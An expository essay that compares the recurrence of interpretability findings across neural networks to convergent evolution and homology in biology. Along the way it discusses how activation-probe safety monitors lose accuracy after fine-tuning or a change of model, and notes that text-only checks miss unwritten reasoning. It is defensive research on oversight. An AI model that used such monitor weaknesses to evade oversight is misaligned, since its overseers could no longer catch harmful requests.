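# When interpretability findings should be expected to recur across architectures

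## Why a finding in one network might hold in another

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a neural network represents, where it represents them, and how its parts work together to produce an output. Strictly, each result is a finding about one network, but researchers usually hope it will hold in others, since many of them work on toy or small language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that if findings carry over, lessons from small models apply to large ones that nobody has examined, and that otherwise every model needs its own lengthy study.

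Suppose a safety team monitors a language model with a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and flags requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitor works well, and then the company replaces the model with one of a different design. The team has to decide whether to rely on the old result, test it again or start over. Companies already depend on interpretability tools. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind runs monitors like this one in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Anthropic used several interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so checks that cover only the text may catch less. This is a reason to expect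 Anthropic to use interpretability more.

Even a small change to a model can make a monitor perform worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two open models, froze the monitors, modified the models in twelve ways and scored the monitors again by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered a monitor's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, did so in 43–54%. Monitors that Duan retrained on the modified models regained most of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still in the model but represented differently.

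### Features, circuits and the tools that look for them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses learned weights to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those activations. For example, when a language model processes the word "dog", its activations may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

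Sometimes one neuron carries a feature, but often a combination of neurons does. Researchers then describe the feature as a direction, meaning a vector in the space of the layer's possible activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives an example from the image classifier InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Researchers still disagree about how common such mixing is. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata now attributes most of InceptionV1's apparent entanglement to faults in its architecture and to weak tools.

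A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. The standard example comes from the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer adds to that vector:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and $f_i^{l}$ is the contribution of a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley", with the name split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. At the first "urs", one attention head adds to the vector the information that the previous token was "D".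 At the second "D", a head in a later layer uses that information to raise the probability of "urs" as the next token. The two heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated text.

Three tools come up often: probes, steering interventions and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier on activations. The simplest kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. The cyberattack monitor is a probe. A steering intervention changes the activations while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of some direction. Adding a direction that represents refusal can make a model decline harmless requests. Steering can therefore test whether information that a probe finds in the activations affects behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network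 that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Given the vector for "dog", it might activate "animal", "pet" and a few others out of many thousands. Each model gets its own dictionary. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, points out that two such dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, so feature 512 in one is unrelated to feature 512 in the other.

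### Seeds and architectures

Two networks with the same design and training recipe end up with different weights if they are trained with different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the random starting weights and, usually, the random order of the training data.

Architectures differ mainly in how they use earlier tokens. In a transformer, attention heads can attend to any earlier token in the context. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design, reads tokens one at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, with learned gates that control how much to keep, add and output. A linear recurrent network also has a fixed-size state $s_t$ but updates it by a linear rule such as $s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t$, which makes training on long texts much faster. State-space models use the same kind of update, in a form taken from control theory. In Mamba, the best-known state-space model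 for language, parts of the rule vary with the input. Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers.

Differences between architectures affect some findings more than others. When "Mr D" appears a second time, a transformer can look back at the first. A purely recurrent model must have stored that "urs" followed "D" before anything in the text made it relevant. Both may complete "Dursley" correctly, but there is no particular reason to expect the same two-head circuit in both, and a model without attention heads cannot contain it in that form. A feature like "animal" seems to depend much less on how the network retrieves information from earlier text.

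### The universality hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran an early systematic test in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers, nearly the same in design as the landmark 2012 network AlexNet, on the same images with different random seeds. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. For each unit in one network, the researchers then found the unit in the same layer of another whose activations were most highly correlated with it. Some first-layer features recurred almost exactly, with correlations near 1, while others had no close counterpart, with correlations as low as about 0.3. The other convolutional layers showed a similar spread.

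Part of the mismatch may come from how networks distribute the same information across units. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent the variation in human faces where another uses five. The two networks would then share a subspace, the set of patterns those units can jointly express, without sharing individual units.

Five years later Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general claim, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the last of three claims they labelled speculative. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four vision networks with different architectures. A couple of these low-level features also formed in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled objects. They described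 this evidence as "anecdotal". They also doubted that correlations like those of Li and colleagues could settle the question, since a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures and still be different features. They wrote that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in full, but would have to concentrate on a few important models, and hope those stopped changing, if it mostly failed.

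Much more evidence has accumulated since. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review reports of similar representations across seeds, widths, architectures, training objectives and even between vision and language models. They compare the pattern to convergent evolution, but caution that nobody yet knows how far it extends, and that the answer depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *What, Where, and How* argues against treating similarity between networks as a single yes-or-no question, as researchers mostly do. In that study, code structure was in early layers of a DeepSeek model and late layers of a Qwen model, but the ranking of how much circuitry different programming languages shared was the same in both.

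### Four explanations for a match

The same finding may seem to appear in two networks for four broad reasons. Similar constraints may have pushed both networks towards it, which is convergence. Both may have inherited it from a common source. They may agree by chance. Or the measurement method may have produced the resemblance.

Biologists have long studied the first two. They call a trait homologous when two species inherited it from a common ancestor, and use "homoplasy" for similarity that common ancestry cannot explain. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) uses "convergent evolution" for any independent evolution of similar traits, and attributes it to natural selection, constraints on what can develop, and random drift.

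The eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (squid, octopus and their relatives) are the textbook case of convergent evolution. Both lineages faced the problem of forming an image, and they separately arrived at the same general layout, a camera eye in which a lens projects an image onto a retina. According to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the last common ancestor of molluscs (which include cephalopods) and chordates (which include vertebrates) had no image-forming eye. The structure of the two eyes also points to separate origins. In a vertebrate eye, light has to cross several layers of cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, while in a cephalopod eye it reaches them directly.

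Parts of those eyes are nonetheless inherited. *The new biology* (2007) says of eyes in general that "some parts of eyes are homologous and some parts are not". More than 60% of the gene transcripts active in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes that descend from the same ancestral genes. Gavriouchkina and colleagues also find signs that two types of photoreceptor and two populations of neurons may go back to an ancestor of nearly all animals with two-sided bodies. The gene *Pax6*, which helps to build eyes in both insects and vertebrates, is older than the eyes of either. According to *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (2012), the two lineages must have begun using it in eyes independently, so a shared gene does not make the eyes themselves homologous.

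Neural networks inherit features and circuits most directly through weights. A fine-tuned model starts with all those of the model it came from. In a wider sense, two models also share a source if they learned from the same teacher model's outputs or from the same data. Shared data is harder to categorize because a dataset is both a common source and a constraint on what training can produce. ImageNet classifiers must distinguish about a hundred dog breeds, and Olah and colleagues accordingly found many neurons for dogs and dog heads in InceptionV1. If another ImageNet network had the same neurons, the dataset's unusual labels would probably be the reason. Curve detectors are more likely to reflect images in general, since almost any photograph contains curves.

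Two networks can share a finding, or seem to, by chance. If a task has two equally good solutions and training reaches each half the time, two runs will agree half the time by luck alone. Luck is a poor explanation for complicated structures. In biology, according to *Detecting macroevolutionary genotype–phenotype associations using error-corrected rates of protein convergence* (2023), traits like the camera eye are extremely unlikely to appear repeatedly through neutral evolution alone. Chance can also make unrelated networks look similar, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Two models of 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 scores will look good even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this inflation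 can grow with the number of pairs $M$, up to a bound proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$.

A finding can also recur because the same measurement artefact appears in each network. Several popular similarity scores compare the overall geometry of two sets of activations. Gröger and colleagues prove that the baseline of these scores for unrelated networks rises with $d/n$, the width of the representation over the number of test inputs, so wider models look more alike. The correction is to shuffle the inputs of one network, which removes any true correspondence, and recompute the score to find the baseline. After this correction, much of the reported convergence between vision and language models disappeared on the global scores, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

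Probes and SAEs can both score well on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. In the paper's equivalent, a probe on the activations of BERT, a language model, predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive, even though BERT's weights were purely random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on random transformers often score about as well on automatic interpretability measures as SAEs trained on real ones. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead and got an interpretability score of 0.87, against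 0.90 for the fully trained version. These results don't show that the features are always illusory, but good scores in two models are weak evidence of a shared finding until someone has run the same method on an untrained network.

### What each explanation predicts

Explaining a shared feature by a common task leads to different predictions about a new case than explaining it by common ancestry. Suppose we discover an unknown animal that hunts by sight in open water. A biologist could reasonably expect it to have an eye that forms an image, whatever its relatives, because the task requires one. The biologist would expect light to cross layers of cells before reaching the photoreceptors, as it does in vertebrates, only if the animal turned out to be a vertebrate.

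A convergent finding should extend to any model under the same constraints, while an inherited one should extend only to models that share its source. If two models match by chance, further matches should be no more common than chance predicts. An artefact will seem to recur in nearly every model, so it is easy to mistake for a universal finding.

For the team with the cyberattack monitor, much depends on where the new model came from. If it is a fine-tuned version of the old one, inheritance gives good reason to expect that it still separates attacks from ordinary requests, although Duan's results suggest that the old probe may no longer line up with the distinction. If another company trained the new model from scratch, inheritance gives no reason to expect this, and the argument has to rely on constraints. Requests for attacks closely resemble legitimate security work, as Kramár and colleagues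 point out, so a model that learns to refuse the one and help with the other has to tell them apart. A model without that training may not need to. Even when both models need the distinction, there is much less reason to expect it in the same layer or along a matching direction than to expect it in some form.

We can rarely tell from the resemblance alone which explanation is right. Scossa and colleagues concede that even in well-studied plants, it is very hard to tell which process produced a given similarity. Biologists can at least use family trees to test formally for common ancestry.

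## How biologists tell convergence from common ancestry

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin treated similarity between species as evidence that they are related, but he called adaptive characters "almost valueless to the systematist". For example, whales and fish both have streamlined bodies and fin-like limbs, which he considered almost no evidence of kinship because swimming favours that shape in any animal. Yet he also argued for common descent from the shared pattern of bones in the human hand, the bat's wing, the porpoise's fin and the horse's leg, even though those bones are useful to all four animals. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, use probability theory to work out when Darwin's warning about adaptive similarities holds.

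### The likelihood test

Biologists start from the law of likelihood. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here the observation is that species A and B both have trait X, and the hypotheses are that the two species share an ancestor and that they don't.

In the simplest case, any ancestor has X with probability $p$ and its descendants always inherit it. If A and B share an ancestor, only that one ancestor needs to have X. If they have separate ancestors, both ancestors need it. The ratio is therefore

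$$\frac{\Pr(\text{both have } X \mid \text{common ancestry})}{\Pr(\text{both have } X \mid \text{separate ancestry})} = \frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}$$

For an arbitrary trait with $p = 0.01$, the ratio is 100. For a trait that circumstances nearly force on every lineage, with $p = 0.95$, it is about 1.05. Even odds on common ancestry would become a probability of 99% in the first case and 51% in the second.

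Two language models that both represent the difference between nouns and verbs are like the second case, since it is hard to predict English text without representing that difference. If the feature were also in the same one of 4,096 neurons in both models, and any other neuron would have worked equally well, the ratio for the shared position would be about 4,096.

The evidence gets stronger as more species share the trait, but only slowly if the trait is nearly forced. With faithful inheritance, the ratio for $n$ species is $1/p^{\,n-1}$. Ten species that share a trait with $p = 0.5$ give a ratio of 512, while twenty that share a trait with $p = 0.95$ give only about 2.65.

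Real inheritance is imperfect, and a trait may change many times between an ancestor and its living descendants. Sober and Steel allow for this with a model in which lineages switch between states at a rate $r$. If the common ancestor lived $t$ units of time ago, the ratio becomes

$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt}$$

The exponential term is 1 when the lineages split and shrinks towards 0 as they change. For the trait with $p = 0.01$, the ratio is 100 at the split and 10.9 once the exponential term has fallen to 0.1.

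The same model gives the chance of finding the trait in a new species, which is closer to what an interpretability researcher wants to know. If one species has the trait, an unrelated species has it with probability $p$, and a relative has it with probability $p + (1-p)e^{-2rt}$. If the exponential term is 0.5, a relative has the arbitrary trait with probability 50.5%, against 1% for an unrelated species. For the nearly forced trait, the probabilities are 97.5% and 95%, so it hardly matters whether the species are related. Researchers can therefore expect a finding to recur widely if it is poor evidence of ancestry, and usually only within the family if it is strong evidence. These calculations treat $p$ as known, but in practice researchers have to estimate it.

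### What the test assumes

Sober and Steel prove that a shared trait favours common ancestry, whatever mixture of selection and random drift produced it, under five assumptions:

- A species has the same chance of having the trait whether or not it shares an ancestor with the other species.
- Given the ancestor's state, the two descendants evolve independently.
- None of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
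- If the species have separate ancestors, the states of those ancestors are independent.
- An ancestor with the trait makes the trait more likely in both descendants, or less likely in both.

The independence assumptions look doubtful for language models, because companies that share no weights still train on much of the same web text. We can partly fix this by defining $p$ as the chance that a model trained from scratch on similar data would have the feature. The dog detectors in ImageNet classifiers then have a high $p$, so they are little evidence of shared weights.

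The last assumption can also fail, and then a match may count against common ancestry. Sober and Steel construct an example in which a trait has three forms. Lineage A can change to form 2 only from form 1, and lineage B only from form 3. Ancestors have forms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and both species have form 2. A single ancestor could produce that result only if it already had form 2, which has probability 0.02. With separate ancestors, each lineage has two suitable starting forms, so the probability is about $0.51^2$, or 0.26, which favours separate ancestry by 13 to 1.

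The test also has to include differences. Sober (2024), in *Common Ancestry*, points out that if a match favours common ancestry, a mismatch must favour separate ancestry. If researchers list ten features that two models share, the list is hard to interpret unless they also report how many features they looked for in both models and found in only one.

### When a useful trait is the better evidence

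Darwin's warning is correct for directional selection, which pushes lineages towards a particular trait. This kind of selection makes unrelated lineages more likely to acquire the trait, so in Sober and Steel's model a shared beneficial trait is weaker evidence of common ancestry than a shared neutral one. A shared harmful trait is stronger evidence than either.

Stabilising selection has the opposite effect because it holds a lineage in its existing state, which slows change without making any one state more likely in advance. Suppose a trait has 100 equally probable forms, so that $p = 0.01$, and drift has reduced the likelihood ratio to about 1.8. If stabilising selection had halved the rate of change, the ratio after the same time would be 10, making the adaptive similarity five and a half times stronger evidence of common ancestry than the neutral one.

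Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code to translate DNA into protein. The code does the same job in all of them, but biologists still count it as strong evidence that all life is related, because many other codes would presumably have worked. It has probably stayed the same because a lineage that changed its code would garble most of its proteins at once.

A language model's tokenizer similarly gives each token an arbitrary number, and the model stops working if someone reshuffles the numbers after training. Two models with identical numbering for tens of thousands of tokens almost certainly got it from the same source, although they may share the tokenizer but no weights. So a trait can be essential and still be good evidence of ancestry, as long as many alternatives would have worked equally well.

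### Finding convergence on a family tree

Biologists usually know from DNA roughly how the species they study are related, and they can use this family tree to trace a trait's history. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, describe ancestral-state reconstruction as the simplest approach. The biologist records which living species have the trait, works back through the tree to infer which ancestors had it, and counts the branches on which it evolved separately.

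Whether biologists infer convergence or common ancestry can depend on their assumptions. Suppose A and B are sister species, C and D are another pair of sisters, and only A and C have the trait. The trait could have been gained twice from a common ancestor of all four that lacked it, which is convergence, or inherited from an ancestor that had it and then lost twice. Both histories explain the pattern equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether the trait is easier to gain or to lose. Castiglione, Serio and colleagues (2019), in *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data*, warn that estimated ancestors depend entirely on the tree, the data and the evolutionary model. Their method lets researchers use fossils in place of the estimates.

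Biologists should also build the tree from evidence other than the trait under study, because convergence can distort the tree. Allard and Kumar, in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, describe how trees based on lysozyme, a digestive enzyme, grouped the langur monkey with cattle and other ruminants. Both ferment leaves in the front part of the gut, and their lysozymes had become similar.

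For traits that vary by degree, biologists can measure how far two lineages have approached each other. Stayton's index $C_1$ is

$$C_1 = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{tip}}}{D_{\text{max}}}$$

where $D_{\text{tip}}$ is the distance between the two living species on some measure of their form, and $D_{\text{max}}$ is the greatest distance between any members of their two lineages, including reconstructed ancestors. If the lineages were once 10 units apart and are now 4 apart, $C_1$ is 0.6, which means that they have closed 60% of the gap. To test whether that could be luck, researchers simulate the trait many times as a random walk along the same tree, known as Brownian motion, and count how often the simulated index is as high.

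Calculating $C_1$ requires no theory about why the lineages became alike, but the index can indicate convergence when lineages have diverged. Suppose two lineages start together at 0 and move steadily in the same direction, one to 10 and the other to 8. They have diverged by 2 units. But the largest distance between any points in their histories is the 10 units between the first lineage's endpoint and the second lineage's starting point, so $C_1$ is 0.8. Newer versions of the index avoid this error by comparing lineages only at the same point in time.

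Another approach is to plot every pair of species by their difference in the trait and their distance on the tree. If the trait evolves by Brownian motion, distant relatives should usually differ more than close ones. An excess of pairs that are far apart on the tree but close in form suggests convergence. Muschick and colleagues used such plots to look for convergence in African cichlid fish. As Speed and Arbuckle note, the plot cannot separate convergence from stasis, in which both species kept an old form. This would be a serious problem for neural networks too, since two fine-tuned models may match because neither changed the feature it started with.

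A method called SURFACE does include a theory of why lineages converge. It models a trait $X$ by an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

$$dX = \alpha(\theta - X)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The first term pulls the trait towards an optimum $\theta$ with strength $\alpha$, and the second adds random change of size $\sigma$. With $\alpha = 0$, this is Brownian motion. SURFACE first adds new optima to branches of the tree as long as they improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. It then merges optima on different branches if one shared value fits about as well as two. Distant branches that end up with the same optimum count as convergent. The method therefore assumes that adaptation causes convergence, so its output can't be independent proof of that.

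Park, Mennecart and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent evolution in toothed whale cochleae*, applied both SURFACE and $C_1$ to the inner ears of 48 species. SURFACE found three convergent groups. One contained the sperm whale and most of the beaked whales, which hunt by sonar at great depth. $C_1$ and related measures showed significant convergence in this group and in the second, a pair of other beaked whales, but not in the third, which contained Dall's porpoise and two small relatives of the sperm whale. River dolphins are a standard example of convergence in other parts of the body, but their inner ears showed none. The SURFACE analysis could use only two summary dimensions of shape, which together covered about 29% of the variation, so a fuller description might have produced different groups.

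Searching through thousands of candidates also produces matches by chance. Allard and Kumar describe a study that reported signs of convergence at more than 200 places in the genomes of echolocating bats and whales. Other researchers ran the same kind of analysis on groups that don't share echolocation, such as bats and cows, and found similar levels of apparent convergence. The reported matches were mostly background, although some hearing genes do show convergence in echolocating mammals, including the gene for prestin, a protein needed to hear high frequencies. In interpretability, untrained networks and shuffled inputs provide the same kind of control.

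### Running evolution again

A family tree records a history that happened only once. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from some earlier point to see whether anything like the present would result, and lamented that nobody could do it. *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, by Blount, Lenski and Losos, reviews experiments that do this on a small scale, mostly with microbes.

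In a parallel replay experiment, identical populations evolve under identical conditions. The longest-running one began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all founded from a single clone and fed on limited glucose. By the time of the 2018 review, they had gone through more than 65,000 generations. All 12 had become much fitter in that environment, with faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations had often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. The populations were therefore most alike in fitness, less alike in which genes had mutated and least alike in their exact mutations. Populations with similar fitness on glucose differed a good deal when researchers tested them on other nutrients. Two neural networks with the same test score may likewise behave differently on inputs unlike their training data.

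By 2018, only one of the 12 populations had evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. Citrate had always been in the growth medium, but the ability appeared only after more than 31,000 generations. To find out why, Blount and colleagues revived frozen samples of that population from 16 points in its history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. The ability reappeared only in samples from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had made it possible, and this population had acquired that mutation by luck. Someone who studied only this population could have correctly explained how *E. coli* feeds on citrate and tested the explanation thoroughly, but it would not have applied to any of the other eleven.

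Historical-difference experiments start from populations that have already diverged. Researchers took a clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew them on maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first but was much more similar after 1,000 generations. Several later experiments also found convergence in fitness, often with lasting genetic differences. In others, selection did not overcome the effects of the earlier history. Blount and colleagues cautiously conclude that convergence becomes less likely the longer populations have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

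Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both live by finding grubs inside dead wood. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and extracts the grub with a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with chisel-like teeth and uses a long, thin finger. Their methods differ because birds have no teeth or hands to adapt, and primates have no beak. A researcher who looks for a transformer's induction circuit in a recurrent network may be making the same mistake as a biologist who looks for a woodpecker's beak and tongue in an aye-aye.

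It is also hard to estimate from natural examples how often a trait evolves under given conditions. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and at least twice in other mammals. But nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions and never evolved them, so even a long list of cases does not show how repeatable the trait is. Interpretability has the same problem if researchers publish the models in which they found a circuit and leave out those in which they looked for it and didn't find it.

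### Parallel evolution and deep homology

Some similarities are partly convergent and partly inherited. Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012), in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, call evolution parallel when populations with the same or closely related ancestors change in the same direction, and convergent when the populations were distantly related and already different. Blount and colleagues prefer to call both convergence, because the boundary is often unclear. In one parallel case, marine sticklebacks have repeatedly colonised fresh water and lost most of their armour plates. All known cases involve the same gene, *Eda*, although changes to several related genes could probably have had a similar effect. This is probably because the marine ancestors already carried a suitable variant at low frequency. Each freshwater population lost its armour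 separately, but did so using a variant it had inherited.

To estimate how often this kind of reuse happens, Conte and colleagues searched 1,612 publications and found 25 that met their criteria. When a trait had evolved repeatedly, the average probability that the same genes were involved was 0.32 in studies that searched the whole genome and 0.55 in studies that tested a gene researchers already suspected, a method that may overstate reuse. The probability fell from about 0.8 for species with a recent common ancestor to between 0.1 and 0.4 for those with the oldest common ancestors.

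Bohutínská and Peichel, in *Divergence time shapes gene reuse during repeated adaptation*, review newer genomic studies and find the same decline in gene reuse over roughly the first million generations after lineages separate. Beyond that the pattern is unclear. In two of the systems they examine, butterflies and cress plants that have adapted to high mountains, the decline seems to come mainly from the loss of shared genetic variants. Much of the repeatability among close relatives may therefore be due to inheritance. Similarly, if two fine-tuned versions of one language model separately learn the same new behaviour, both may have built it from a feature already in the base model. The match would then be weak evidence about models trained from scratch.

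Deep homology is a similar mixture on a much longer timescale. Distant species build quite different structures with regulatory genes they inherited from a common ancestor. The usual example is *Pax6*, which vertebrates and insects separately began to use in making eyes. *Primer and interviews*, a review of developmental evolution, reports that when researchers switched on the mouse version of *Pax6* in the wrong tissue of a fly, the fly grew extra eye units of the compound, insect kind, so the gene is surprisingly interchangeable between animals with very different eyes.

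When only part of a similarity comes from common ancestry, biologists state the level at which they claim homology. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* gives the example of bird and bat wings. They are homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from an early four-limbed ancestor, but not as wings, because flight evolved separately in each group. A claim that two models share a circuit by descent also needs to state the level, because the models may have inherited one attention head in the circuit and acquired the rest separately.

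Even a shared set of regulatory genes may have less to do with ancestry than it seems. In *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) simulated lineages that each evolved the same new trait by adjusting the activity of 50 regulatory genes. The mathematics resembles solving simultaneous equations. If a trait requires only that $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, countless pairs of activity levels work. If it also requires that $x_1 - x_2 = 2$, the only solution is $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 4$. Lineages with different starting points found different solutions when the trait had few dimensions, but moved towards the same pattern of gene activity as the number of dimensions grew, even though no ancestor had anything like the trait.

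This offers an alternative to the usual explanation of deep homology, which is that a simple precursor of the structure already existed in the common ancestor. Ancestry still plays a part, since every simulated lineage had the same 50 genes. The convergence also weakened when Jiang and colleagues let the genes' effects evolve as well as their activity.

### Translating the terms to neural networks

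Most of these ideas have a reasonable counterpart in machine learning. In the table below, a checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training.

| Biology | Neural networks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | A line of weight descent, such as a base model and its fine-tuned versions | A model can have several parents |
| Common ancestor | The checkpoint from which two models were both developed | Developers often still have it, so nobody needs to reconstruct it |
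| Trait | A finding at a stated level of description: a feature, circuit or direction | Researchers often need an auxiliary tool, such as a probe or SAE, to see it at all |
| Environment | The task, data and training objective | Shared data can be a common source as well as a constraint |
| Inherited body plan | The architecture and tokenizer | Engineers can replace either one in a single step |
| Parallel replay | Repeated training from the same starting weights, with the data in a different order | Researchers can also vary the starting weights, which has no close biological equivalent |
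| Historical-difference experiment | Training models with different pasts on the same new data | Researchers can choose the pasts |
| Revival of a frozen sample | Further training from an old checkpoint | Researchers can repeat the later steps exactly |
| Parallel evolution | Two versions of one base model separately acquire the same feature | The versions may also share fine-tuning data |
| Deep homology | Separately acquired circuits that reuse an inherited component | Researchers can disable the component in both models and compare the effects |

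The analogy between evolution and training is weakest for the process of change. Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the current examples, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. In evolution, mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection acts on differences between members of a population, whereas an ordinary training run has only one network. We therefore have no reason to expect biological numbers, such as the 0.32 probability of gene reuse or the million generations over which reuse declines, to carry over to networks. Researchers would also have to test Brownian motion and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process as descriptions of training before relying on them. The likelihood ratio is safer to borrow because it requires only the probability of a match under each hypothesis, whether selection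 or gradient descent produced the match.

Engineers sometimes merge two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, or distil one company's model into another's by training the second on the first's outputs. Biology also has exceptions to the tree, such as hybrids and gene transfer between microbes, but the comparative methods described above all take a tree as input. A merged model belongs on two branches, and distillation can make models behave alike even when they share no weights. Researchers therefore have to establish how models are related before counting them as separate cases.

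The remaining difference, that training can be repeated exactly, is mostly an advantage. With the same seed, data, code and suitable hardware settings, a training run can reproduce the same weights. Biologists can revive a frozen bacterium, but they cannot make the same mutations occur again. Their closest equivalent is digital organisms, self-copying computer programs whose whole history is recorded. An exact rerun gives researchers a baseline, so they can change one factor, train again and attribute any difference to that factor. It provides no evidence about recurrence, because it has to give the same result. To measure recurrence, researchers can train many small networks independently and count how many develop a feature, which directly estimates the $p$ that biologists usually have to infer. This is far too expensive for the largest models, so their estimates have to come from smaller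 ones and depend on the assumption that size does not change $p$.

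## Deciding what counts as the same mechanism

Before researchers can count how many networks develop a mechanism, they have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study a task that networks can solve with different algorithms. A network receives ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, and has to determine whether they are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. One network might sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another might look for duplicates, because ten numbers from that range must include all ten values if none repeats.

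Two networks that both sort numbers may do so with different parts, such as attention heads in different layers. Even if the parts correspond, the networks may encode the numbers along unrelated directions. Anyone claiming that a mechanism recurs therefore has to specify whether the networks share a behaviour, an algorithm, an arrangement of parts or a representation. Sharing one doesn't guarantee sharing another. For example, two networks can represent numbers by the same periodic features but combine them in different steps.

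The level also affects how surprising a match is. If training rewards two networks for detecting permutations, both will almost certainly do it, so $p$ is close to 1 for the behaviour. $p$ is lower for any one algorithm if several work, and much lower for a particular set of heads. Suppose the safety team trains separate cyberattack probes on its old and new models, and both work. This shows that both models represent the distinction in a form that a simple classifier can use, but not that the distinction affects whether either model refuses, or that the two compute it in the same way.

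### Five axes of correspondence

Interpretability papers often report a circuit as a list of locations, which are usually the part of the finding least likely to carry over to another model. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, an open language model, link adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model with another random seed, we would have basically no reason to expect the same two heads to link them, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

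In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond.

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have heads that continue repeated text |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
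| Positional | Where it is, in absolute or relative terms | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | The heads use the output of previous-token heads in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | Its geometry in weight or activation space | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The other axes can strengthen the case, or describe how two circuits with the same function differ. Induction circuits match on several axes. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. They also match on the relational axis, but partly by definition, since researchers define the circuit as a pair of heads that work together. Trott knew of no test of the configurational axis.

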